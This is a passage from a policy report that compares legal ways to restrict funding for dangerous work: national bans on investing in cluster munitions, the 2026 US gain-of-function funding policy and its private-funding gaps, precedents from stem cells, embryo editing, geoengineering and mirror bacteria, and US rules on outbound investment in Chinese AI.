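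PAX's account of four national bans, as they stood in 2018, shows how much they varied:

| Country | Who must comply | What the law forbids | Main limits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Everyone | Loans, guarantees, and buying shares or bonds for oneself | Index funds and separate projects are exempt | Five years in prison and a €25,000 fine |
| Liechtenstein | Everyone | Loans and gifts for the weapons, and shares or bonds bought to get around that ban | The investor must act wilfully | Five years in prison |
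| Luxembourg | Everyone | Financing cluster munitions | The investor must act knowingly | Ten years in prison and a €1 million fine |
| Netherlands | Financial institutions | Loans to makers and their majority owners, and investments in them | Index funds are exempt if makers are under 5% of the total; separate projects are exempt | A €1 million fine |

Ireland restricted only how officials invest certain public money. Its national pension reserve had already announced it would withdraw €27 million from six companies that made the weapons.

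The exemption for separate projects is the weakest part of the Belgian and Dutch laws. A bank may lend an arms company money to develop a civilian helicopter, for example, if the company confirms in writing that it won't spend the loan on cluster munitions. PAX objects that the company can then move its own money from the helicopter to the bombs. It also reports no known case of anyone financing a cluster munition project separately, because companies tend to use general loans. A law that banned only loans for the weapons themselves would therefore apply to almost no loans.

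It is much less clear whether these laws have reduced the number of cluster munitions. Between 2004 and 2007, before most of the laws existed, banks from 13 countries provided $12.6 billion in credit to six makers of the weapons, according to research published by BankTrack, a group that monitors banks. Much of that money presumably paid for other things, since large arms companies make many products. No study seems to separate the effect of the investment bans from the effect of everything else that happened afterwards.

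The effect of the investment bans is hard to isolate, partly because some investors had left before the law required it. Opinio Juris' *Belgium Criminalizes Investing in Cluster Munitions* (2007) notes that the Belgian bank KBC had already excluded cluster munitions makers from all its investments, and that its rival Fortis said it had stopped investing in them. The bans also spread alongside a treaty that forbids production directly. UN News (2025) reports that eighteen countries have stopped making the weapons and that all of them except Argentina have joined the treaty. The treaty would have required those seventeen to stop even if banks had been willing to lend to the manufacturers.

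Seventeen countries still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make them for the United States. A company with a contract like that is paid by a government and can borrow from banks in countries that don't ban investment in these weapons. By April 2026, only 12 members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had passed laws against such investment, according to the convention's *Basic Background Information* (2026).

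The bans may plausibly work by making the weapons shameful, even where money remains available, as some campaigners would argue. But the law would then have much the same effect as the banks' own policies, and companies can keep making shameful weapons as long as an army wants to buy them. In 2016 Textron, then the last American maker, said it would stop production and blamed the difficulty of getting official approval for sales abroad, which suggests that a lack of customers mattered more than a lack of lenders.

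### How far the precedents reach

The weapons laws show that legislatures can punish a funder who knows that the money will pay for something forbidden, even if somebody else does the work. This rebuts the broadest claim made for private funders of AGI, that they aren't responsible for work that somebody else does. A person who pays for an AI system because a group needs it to develop a biological weapon can already be guilty under section 175, just as if they had paid for laboratory equipment.

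But none of these laws forbid the purpose of a company that builds AGI to cure diseases or to make money. An investor who thinks the system might kill everyone is much like the investor in gain-of-function research, who knows about the danger but isn't paying for a weapon. Congress could copy the test from the Biological Weapons Convention and require every AGI project to have a peaceful purpose, but nearly all of them would pass.

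The nuclear ban looks more promising because it forbids a device. Its definition works because an atomic bomb has one main purpose. An AGI would have many, so a ban would have to define it by its abilities, which raises the same difficulties as the definitions in the Sanders-Casar bill. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to copy the exception for governments, which people who fear that any AGI could escape control would have little reason to want.

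The cluster munitions laws are the closest match, because a country can forbid investment in a product without accusing its makers of bad intentions. In 2009, without waiting for a worldwide treaty, Belgium also barred banks and funds from financing makers of weapons containing depleted uranium, a dense metal used to pierce armour. BankTrack reports that the law obliged Belgian institutions to end investments in large American and British arms companies. A country that banned AGI at home could likewise forbid its banks to finance foreign developers and publish a list of the companies to avoid.

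Some details would work badly for AI, however. If the ban exempted separate projects, an AI developer could borrow for a data centre by promising to use it only for customer service, then train AGI on the older chips this freed up. Removing that exemption would cut off finance for the whole company, including its harmless products. That may be acceptable for an arms maker that can drop one weapon and get off the list, but it would be a much bigger step against Alphabet or Microsoft.

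Index funds would also be a problem. The Dutch exemption applies only when the forbidden companies make up less than 5% of an index. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon alone make up far more than that in the main American share indexes, so if they were forbidden, ordinary pension savers' funds would have to sell them or stop following the index. Belgium's exemption has no such limit, so the same funds could keep all their shares.

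Belgium had also outlawed cluster munitions before it told banks to stop financing their makers, so banks could look up the legal definition of the banned product. AI investors have no comparable legal definition.

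## What happens when only public funding is restricted

The US government has an official definition of the virology research it wants to stop. Since July 2026 it has refused to fund that research, on the grounds that nobody should do it in any country. A company or a rich donor can still pay for the same experiment, as long as the laboratory obeys the laws on handling dangerous pathogens and nobody is making a weapon. Anyone who thinks restricting public funding is enough has to show that private money won't replace it.

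### How the federal ban works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. He told agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy. They took more than a year to publish the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which is dated 20 July 2026 and came out on 28 July.

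The policy bans federal funding for research on a germ or toxin that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (described below)
2. weakening the body's immune response to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
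5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Without this second condition, the ban would cover much routine work. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to mice to test a vaccine, and that changes the species the virus infects.

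Earlier federal policies relied mainly on lists of named germs. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the new policy could apply to any biological agent. Scientists can no longer avoid review by choosing an unlisted germ, but they will find it harder to predict what reviewers will decide.

Suppose a university virologist wants a federal grant to study how a bat virus enters human cells. She must first attest in writing whether the project meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If she plans to make the virus infect people more easily, and an escape could cause a serious outbreak, no federal agency can fund her. If experts would see only a non-trivial chance of that result, the project is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency can fund it after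 a review.

For the review, she and a university committee of at least five experts weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must change the experiment so that the dangerous result does not occur, because better containment alone is not enough. The funding agency sends the plan to a single review body for the whole government, which should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The policy calls this body independent, though the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it.

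The system depends heavily on scientists' own descriptions of their work. As a check, the review body can audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists deny that a project is dangerous. A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to comply can lose current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and the government can hold the violation against the university too. According to Mondaq, false statements could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

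One passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to publish detailed guidance, and another gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026. The National Institutes of Health (NIH)'s *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also gives mid-November as the starting date. As of early December, no agency appears to have published its guidance, and the government does not appear to have announced the review body, which was due on 18 October.

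Until both exist, NIH is keeping the projects it flagged as potentially dangerous on hold. This delays borderline public research that reviewers might have approved and does not affect private research.

### Where private money stands

The duties depend on who pays for the project and on whether the laboratory's institution receives federal money for other work:

| Type of research | Treatment under the July 2026 policy |
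|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research with federal funding | Banned |
| Borderline research with federal funding | Allowed after review |
| Either type with private funding, at an institution that receives federal life sciences money | The institution must look for it and report it every year |
| Either type with private funding, at any other institution | Equivalent oversight "strongly encouraged" |
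| Purely computational design, such as planning a new virus on a computer | Not banned unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list |

The reporting rule closes part of an old gap. In October 2022, scientists at Boston University drew criticism for combining the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and so had no duty to clear them with NIH. Under the new policy, a university in that position would have to check whether the project met the definition and report it if it did.

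Large universities have a strong reason to comply. A university that receives $400 million a year in federal life sciences funding could lose $2 billion over five years for hiding a $1 million private project. But a start-up with no federal grants has no such funding to lose. The policy's only warning to such companies is that poor oversight may affect their eligibility for federal funding and contracts later. That might worry a company that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but not one with only private customers.

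It isn't clear whether a university with federal grants may do dangerous gain-of-function research with private money. Trump's order told agencies to make grant recipients certify that they don't conduct or fund "dangerous gain-of-function research or other life-science research in foreign countries" that might do serious harm. The certification rules out gain-of-function work everywhere, whoever pays, if "in foreign countries" applies only to the other research, but it covers only work abroad if the phrase applies to both.

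The second reading fits the July policy better, because universities would have little to report if they could not do such research. The policy also leaves this certificate out of the terms it lists for every grant. It strongly encourages universities to write plans to stop privately funded work of this kind, but does not tell them to stop it.

A professor could also set up a separate company for the private project. Under the policy, the company would count as its own research institution, and without federal money it would not have to report. The professor would still have to disclose the company's support when applying for a federal grant, so the government might learn that the company existed but not what experiments it was doing.

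The public may learn even less. Trump's order called for a public source of information on dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work where the law allowed. Under the July policy, however, agencies are to treat reports on private work as proprietary business information where appropriate, so someone who lives next to a laboratory might never find out that it had reported such a project.

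Other American laws leave much of this gap open. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer listed germs and toxins, regardless of who funds the work.

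The programme covers highly pathogenic bird flu, so a private laboratory that wanted to repeat the ferret experiments would have to register. It does not cover ordinary seasonal flu, or horsepox, which David Evans rebuilt with a drug company's money. Evans worked in Canada, where the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for work with most germs that cause human disease, regardless of who funds it.

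The exemption for computational work may become more important as AI improves. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor how biologists use AI. Under the exemption, a company can use an AI model to design a more contagious virus without breaking the policy, though a federally funded laboratory could not then build it. In September 2025 scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research centre founded by private donors, announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. They had left viruses that infect people out of the model's training data, a precaution that no federal law required. Rules on American investment in China, however, cover some AI models trained on biological data, according to Holland & Knight's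 *Outbound And Down* (2026).

### The strategy that was due in November 2025

The White House knew about the gap when it wrote the executive order. Section 5 gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and carry out a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research that has no federal funding. If they lacked the legal power to do this, they had to send the President a legislative proposal by the same date. Elliott (2025), writing for business lawyers, read this section as a hint that the government would start to regulate private biotechnology laboratories.

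No such strategy appears to have been published. In the first footnote of the July 2026 policy, issued more than eight months after the deadline, the government accepted that only a new statute could stop all such research and funding by American entities, and said an interagency working group would explore the options. In November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described the group's work as yet to come. Officials may have sent the President a proposal privately, since the order did not require them to publish it, but the government would be unlikely to need a working group to explore options if it already had a finished strategy.

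The footnote is right that a statute is needed, because a president can attach conditions to federal grants but generally can't make a private experiment a crime. The government's biosecurity advisers had already recommended in 2016 that it find a way to oversee the riskiest gain-of-function research regardless of who paid for it.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has argued in Senate testimony for an independent laboratory safety agency that neither performs nor funds research, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees reactors without building them. NIH funds much of the research it supervises, which gives it an incentive to judge that research favorably. An independent agency could also tell scientists in advance whether an experiment was legal. It would need inspectors and a reliable way to find small laboratories. It might also become overcautious,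 because people would blame it for an epidemic but seldom for stopping research that could have led to a vaccine.

Congress could instead ban the research and punish anyone who knowingly paid for it. The ban would cover investors in well-intentioned gain-of-function work, which the weapons laws do not. But the July policy's definition would need more detail before a prosecutor could use it. Grant officials can discuss borderline cases with a scientist beforehand, whereas a criminal court would have to decide afterwards whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A licensing system would avoid most of this problem, because the main offence would be working without a licence.

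Several other reforms would still be tied to federal funding. The Risky Research Review Act would create a board to review proposals for federal funding (Congressional Research Service). NIH (2026) has drafted a broader safety policy that would add naturally occurring germs to its rules on genetically modified ones, but would bind only institutions that NIH supports. The agency took public comments on the draft until 19 October (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

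The bill that would do the most about private work is S.3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen orders for dangerous germs and customers for people who might misuse them, according to Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026).

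According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, the government would keep a list of worrying sequences, and auditors would check each company's screening. Companies would also support a system to catch customers who split a dangerous order among several suppliers, without revealing customers' private data. Fines could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company.

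The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the bill, reports that many of the leading American companies already meet such standards. A legal duty would matter most for the companies that don't, because a customer with bad intentions would look for the least careful supplier.

However, companies may struggle to apply the standards. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, the lawyer Ashwin Ram (2026) explains that from 13 October 2026 a federal standard calls for them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble a known germ. Eleven days before the change, the government had not issued its promised guidance.

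S.3741 would not have stopped the horsepox project either. Evans bought his DNA openly from a commercial supplier in Germany. Good screening would have flagged the order and then shown that the customer was legitimate. The bill mainly guards against people who want DNA for an attack, and it leaves a respectable laboratory free to do a risky experiment with private money.

Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, support S.3741 as a first step towards clear oversight of biological risks, which they say the country still lacks. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and faces the same January 2027 deadline as the AI bills.

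### Objections from scientists

Many infectious disease experts think the federal ban is already too broad, and they would have more reason to object if Congress extended it to private laboratories. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports their fear that limiting carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

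In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a group that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, welcomed better oversight but made a related complaint. It warned that the 2025 order did not define the paused research well and could stop a wide range of experiments. Elliott adds that universities had less than two weeks to check thousands of projects and that scientists who lost grants had little chance to appeal.

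The July policy addresses some of this. It has fuller definitions and a route for borderline projects, and it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. But under a footnote in the definition of banned research, officials must weigh the possible benefits against the harm, with no explanation of how much benefit would be enough. Scientists can't tell whether a valuable vaccine project with a substantial risk could ever qualify.

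In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) rejects the argument from preparedness altogether. In 2012 Anthony Fauci, then head of the US institute for infectious diseases, defended the ferret experiments by arguing that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began. He also argues that such research cannot predict the next pandemic. The pandemic that followed the experiments came from a coronavirus, not from the bird flu that the two teams had studied.

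His complaint about the missing analysis is strong, since a funder should weigh the risks before an experiment starts. His point about prediction is weaker, because health officials can use a list of dangerous mutations to judge a bird flu strain already circulating, even if nobody can predict which virus will cause the next pandemic. But to justify a particular experiment, its defenders would need to show that safer methods, such as tests with viruses that cannot reproduce, would not give the same information.

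In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and praises its review of borderline cases, because no one can list in advance everything biologists might do. A defender of the research could still find it odd that the ban falls on university scientists, who usually publish their results, and spares companies, which often keep theirs secret, as could a critic who thinks the work is too dangerous for anyone to do, since part of it remains legal.

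### Stem cell research after 2001

The effect of restricting only public funding depends partly on whether private funders want to fill the gap. The best-documented example is research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists usually obtain these cells by destroying embryos a few days old, and Congress has barred federal funding for that since 1996. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, to isolate the cells for the first time in 1998.

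On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. A cell line is a family of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The government first counted more than 60 eligible lines, but only 21 became available to researchers.

Private donors soon paid for new human embryonic stem cell lines. By March 2004 Douglas Melton's team at Harvard had made 17 lines with money from the university, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and a diabetes charity. The Starr Foundation gave three New York institutions $50 million in 2005, and the Broad Foundation gave the University of Southern California $25 million in 2006. NIH spent about $42 million on human embryonic stem cells in fiscal year 2007. The gifts covered several years and sometimes paid for buildings, so they aren't directly comparable with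 NIH's annual spending, but private donors could clearly match a large part of it.

The largest replacement for federal funding came from a state government. California's voters approved $3 billion in 2004, an average of $300 million a year, which was about seven times what NIH was spending. Lawsuits held up the state's bonds until 2007, and in the meantime private backers lent the new stem cell agency about $45 million.

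At first, this money did not fully make up for the federal limits. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates that American research in the field fell 35 to 40% below its expected level after Bush's decision. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery depended on elite American universities and on scientists who worked with partners abroad. Laboratories with federal grants also had to keep federally funded equipment away from the new lines, so some bought a second set. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

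A ban on public money therefore slowed this research for a few years without stopping it. Private money might replace less of the funding for dangerous virology, because stem cells attracted charities that wanted cures and companies that hoped to sell them, while no patients need a more contagious flu virus and it is hard to turn into a product. But the stem cell figures cover a whole field, and a single virology experiment can be enough to start an epidemic. If private funders replaced only 5% of the lost money, that could be too little to sustain a field of medicine but still enough to pay for several projects as cheap as the horsepox project.

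### Embryo editing and solar geoengineering

Heritable embryo editing makes genetic changes to an embryo that any resulting child could pass on. NIH announced in April 2015 that it would not fund the editing of human embryos. Two years later, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon edited embryos to correct a mutation that causes heart disease, with money from its university, charities and foreign institutions. The team did not try to start a pregnancy.

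Investors have since become more ambitious. In October 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that Preventive, a company led by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, had raised $30 million to study whether editing embryos for reproduction could be safe. This was the largest known investment in the idea. The *Wall Street Journal* named Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, among the backers. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar aims that year.

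These companies show that private investors will fund a field that the main public funder avoids, even when most scientists oppose its use in patients. The companies still can't legally try to produce a baby from an edited embryo in the United States. A clinical trial would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since December 2015 Congress has forbidden the FDA to spend money considering such applications.

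This is also a limit on public spending, but it works as a ban on private trials because nobody can run one without the FDA's permission. Congress could not use the same method against privately funded gain-of-function research, since in most cases no federal agency has to approve it. The FDA's rule also applies only within the United States, and the *Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at the United Arab Emirates as a place to work.

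Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could reduce heatwaves, but it might also change rainfall in countries that never agreed to it. No federal rule bars public funding for this research, but the government spent little on it. Congress first dedicated money to it in December 2019, when it provided $4 million for studies of the upper atmosphere.

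Private donors, including Bill Gates, supported a research programme at Harvard that planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon. The team chose Sweden for a first flight to test the equipment. Sweden's state-owned space company cancelled the flight in 2021 after protests from the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. The donors had supplied enough money, but the scientists also needed a launch site and some public acceptance.

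Smaller operators needed much less money. Make Sunsets, a start-up that had raised $750,000, drew attention in December 2022 because its founder had released two balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking permission. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate. Mexico's government responded in January 2023 by announcing it would prohibit such experiments.

Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million. Its investors are partly betting that governments will eventually pay for its particles and equipment. Governments could probably discourage investors by promising never to buy the technology, but the effect may be small because a later government could break that promise.

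Legislators can also write rules that apply regardless of who funds the work, as they have for geoengineering. Since the 1970s, federal law has required anyone who tries to modify the weather in the United States to report it to the government. In 2025, Florida went further and made it a crime to release substances to change the weather or the amount of sunlight. A similar reporting law for dangerous biology would be a modest step, but officials would at least learn how much private research there is.

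### The request not to fund mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

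In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the danger of mirror bacteria. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade, and they recommended that governments not permit research aimed at making one and that funders announce they would not support it. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves. They did not object to mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

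The request not to fund the creation of mirror organisms went to every funder, public or private, before any company had a product to defend. The July 2026 policy made part of that request a rule by banning federal funding for such work. Private funders can still ignore the request, but no private effort to build a mirror bacterium is publicly known. This absence is weak evidence that the request works, because the project is extremely difficult, has no obvious customer and would have attracted few investors anyway.

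Asking funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria is less likely to work if the cost falls. Companies that make mirror proteins for drugs may develop many of the tools needed to make a mirror bacterium, and each improvement would make the last steps cheaper. At present, a few well-advised funders could stop the project by refusing to pay for it. Once a single donor can afford it, the project would be subject to the unilateralist's curse: it could go ahead if just one donor misjudged the risk, even if all the others refused.

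## Rules that already ban some private investments in AI

Since January 2025, US law has barred Americans from buying stakes in some Chinese AI companies. Whether a purchase is legal can depend on how much computing power the company used to train its models, so the rules offer some evidence on whether a government can identify dangerous investments in advance. The evidence is imperfect because the rules apply only to companies with ties to China, so an American can freely invest in a company that builds the same model in California.

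President Biden ordered the limits in August 2023, and the Treasury turned them into detailed regulations known as Part 850. They are meant to keep American investors from helping China's military and intelligence services. The Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, which introduced the final regulations, explains that American investors can bring prestige, management help and contacts as well as money.

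### Who must comply and which deals count

The rules bind every "US person", which means American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. A US person must also take all reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making a banned investment. An American partner in a Singapore fund can't avoid the ban by directing the fund to make the investment.

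The company that receives the money must be a "covered foreign person". This usually means a company that works on one of the listed technologies and either has its headquarters or main place of business in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or is at least half owned by Chinese persons. A company elsewhere can also count if it has a stake in such a business or a seat on its board, and that business accounts for more than half of the company's revenue, profit or spending.

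The rules cover purchases of shares, joint ventures, new operations in China and some investments in foreign funds. They also cover loans that the lender can convert into shares or that give the lender rights like a shareholder's, but not ordinary loans. If Anthropic were Chinese, the rules would cover the convertible notes from Amazon and Google, but probably not Broadcom's loan for renting chips.

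The rules exempt shares that trade on a stock exchange, as well as mutual funds and index funds. An American can therefore buy listed shares in Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, however much computing those models used. Investors lose the exemption if they get more say over the company than small shareholders normally have. This limit fits the idea that responsibility should depend on control, but the exemptions still let American savers own part of some of China's largest AI developers.

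Limited partners, who put money into a fund but don't manage it, have their own exception. An American limited partner in a foreign fund can commit up to $2 million without restriction. A university endowment that wanted to commit $10 million would need the fund's binding promise not to use the endowment's money for a banned deal. The fund could keep that promise by spending the endowment's $10 million on German companies and other investors' money on Chinese ones.

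### The computing thresholds

Part 850 bans investment in Chinese companies that develop AI designed only for, or intended for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. It also bans investment in Chinese companies that train very large models, whatever their purpose. *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a chart of the rules by the law firm Pillsbury, gives the limit as 10²⁵ computational operations in training, or 10²⁴ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

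Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and about three days to perform 10²⁴. Below these limits, an investor may buy a stake but must notify the Treasury if training took more than 10²³ operations. The investor must also give notice if the company intends its AI for certain uses, including cybersecurity and the control of robots. For other models, the rules work like this:

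| Operations used in training | Model trained mainly on biological sequences | Any other model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ | Allowed | Allowed |
| Above 10²³, up to 10²⁴ | Allowed with notice | Allowed with notice |
| Above 10²⁴, up to 10²⁵ | Banned | Allowed with notice |
| Above 10²⁵ | Banned | Banned |

Suppose an American fund wants to invest $20 million in each of two private Chinese companies. One makes a model that designs proteins, and the other makes a model that writes text. Both models were trained using 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The fund can't invest in the protein company because its model exceeds the limit for biological models. It can invest in the text company if it notifies the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

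The lower limit reflects a reasonable fear that models trained on biological data could help someone design a weapon. But the protein company might only design enzymes for washing powder, while the text model might be able to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Officials can use the amount of computing to estimate roughly how powerful a model is, but not what it can do.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each piece of data, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations for Evo 2. If a Chinese company had built the model, Americans could not have bought shares in that company privately, but no federal rule stopped anyone from funding Evo 2 in the United States.

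The Chinese developer DeepSeek alarmed American officials and investors in January 2025 with a reasoning model built on its earlier V3 model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, so the same rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the amount that triggers a ban. Unless DeepSeek intended the model for military or surveillance use, an American could have bought a stake and would only have had to notify the Treasury.

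### Checking, notice and penalties

Investors have to work out for themselves whether the rules apply. They are liable if they knew the relevant facts, thought them highly probable or could have discovered them through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry". This duty is much stricter than the one in the biological weapons laws, under which an investor who asks too few questions is probably not liable. The rules show that Congress or an agency can make funders investigate what they are paying for.

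The Treasury receives notices of deals after they happen rather than approving them in advance. It also looks for deals that investors failed to report, and can order an investor to sell a banned stake. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the deal or about $378,000 (in 2025), whichever is greater. If the fund in the example bought its $20 million stake in the protein company anyway, it could owe up to $40 million. A wilful breach can also bring up to 20 years in prison under the emergency powers law that authorises the rules.

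Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, paid the first fine, $200,000, for failing to give notice of an investment. A Chinese fund it controlled had put $92,500 into Noematrix, a Chinese AI and robotics company, in April 2025. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring and announced the penalty on 7 October 2026. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the fine to July.

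This case suggests that officials can find even small investments. But it took about a year and a half, and Noematrix had the money throughout.

### The COINS Act and a flat ban on AI

Biden's order relied on emergency powers, so a later president could have cancelled it. On 18 December 2025 President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which gives the programme a basis in statute. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* explains that ending it would now effectively require Congress to agree. But the act's provisions expire after seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*.

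The COINS Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries, and adds hypersonic systems and supercomputing to the list of technologies. It gives the Treasury $150 million a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Hypersonic* (2025). It lets the Treasury set the technical limits and requires it to issue new regulations by 13 March 2027. Part 850 applies until they take effect.

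The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and invited comments until 7 December. It would bar Americans from making a covered investment in any company from the listed countries that develops any AI system. For AI, it would remove the computing thresholds, the tests of intended use and the option of giving notice. The proposal uses the term "super intelligence" for all AI, regardless of how capable a system is, because an executive order of September 2026 directed agencies to use it.

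Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the proposal would treat a company as a developer even if it only extended the abilities of someone else's model, for example by building an agent on top of it. The proposal would therefore ban investment in a Chinese start-up that sold a restaurant-booking assistant based on a licensed model. Holland & Knight clarifies that the exception for investments of $50,000 or less covers only deals that require notice, so it would not help anyone who wanted to invest in AI, although KSAT reports that the whole rule would apply only above that amount.

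In the example of the two companies, the fund could now invest in neither. It could still buy shares in Chinese AI developers if they were listed, because the exception for such shares would remain.

According to Holland & Knight, the Treasury explained that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". It also found intended uses harder to separate. After less than two years of trying to distinguish the worrying AI companies from the rest, this well-resourced agency proposed to stop. That is awkward for anyone who wants to regulate AI funding according to how dangerous the AI is.

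But the Treasury had little reason to persist. When it bans a harmless investment in a Chinese company, that company bears much of the cost, and the American investor can put the money elsewhere. A mistaken ban on investment in American companies would attract far more opposition. The Treasury's statement also does not address whether several measures together would work. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes that the COINS Act did not require a flat ban and expects the Treasury's choice of one to draw substantial comment.

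The biotechnology rules are less closely tied to how dangerous the work is. The COINS Act doesn't name biotechnology, but the Treasury proposes to ban investment in Chinese companies that do many kinds of biotechnology work, including on vaccines, cancer-fighting antibodies and biofuels. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start by requiring investors to report their deals, which would have helped it learn where the risks were (*Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, 2026). The US government had published its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research three months before the proposal, so it could have limited the ban to companies doing that research.

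The proposal would also make it harder to hide a company's nationality. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify its review of an investment by the American firm Benchmark in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Under the proposal, officials could also consider where a company does its main business and whether Chinese persons direct it.

### Senator Hawley's bill

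In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its new model, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, trading AI technology with China, or investing in Chinese AI development. Unlike Part 850, it has no computing threshold.

The prison terms in Hawley's bill come from existing export control law, which allows up to 20 years for wilful violations. News reports pointed out that downloading a DeepSeek model might count as importing Chinese AI and so be a crime. The bill has not passed and faces the same January 2027 deadline as the others. The Treasury's proposed investment rules come close to what Hawley wanted, but they exempt listed shares and, according to the law firm article on the Amidi case, carry only civil penalties.

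Hawley later sponsored the bill to evaluate advanced AI in the United States for catastrophic risks. That bill would let Americans keep funding a domestic developer while officials studied whether its models might escape control, whereas his earlier bill would make it illegal for them to fund even a harmless Chinese chatbot.

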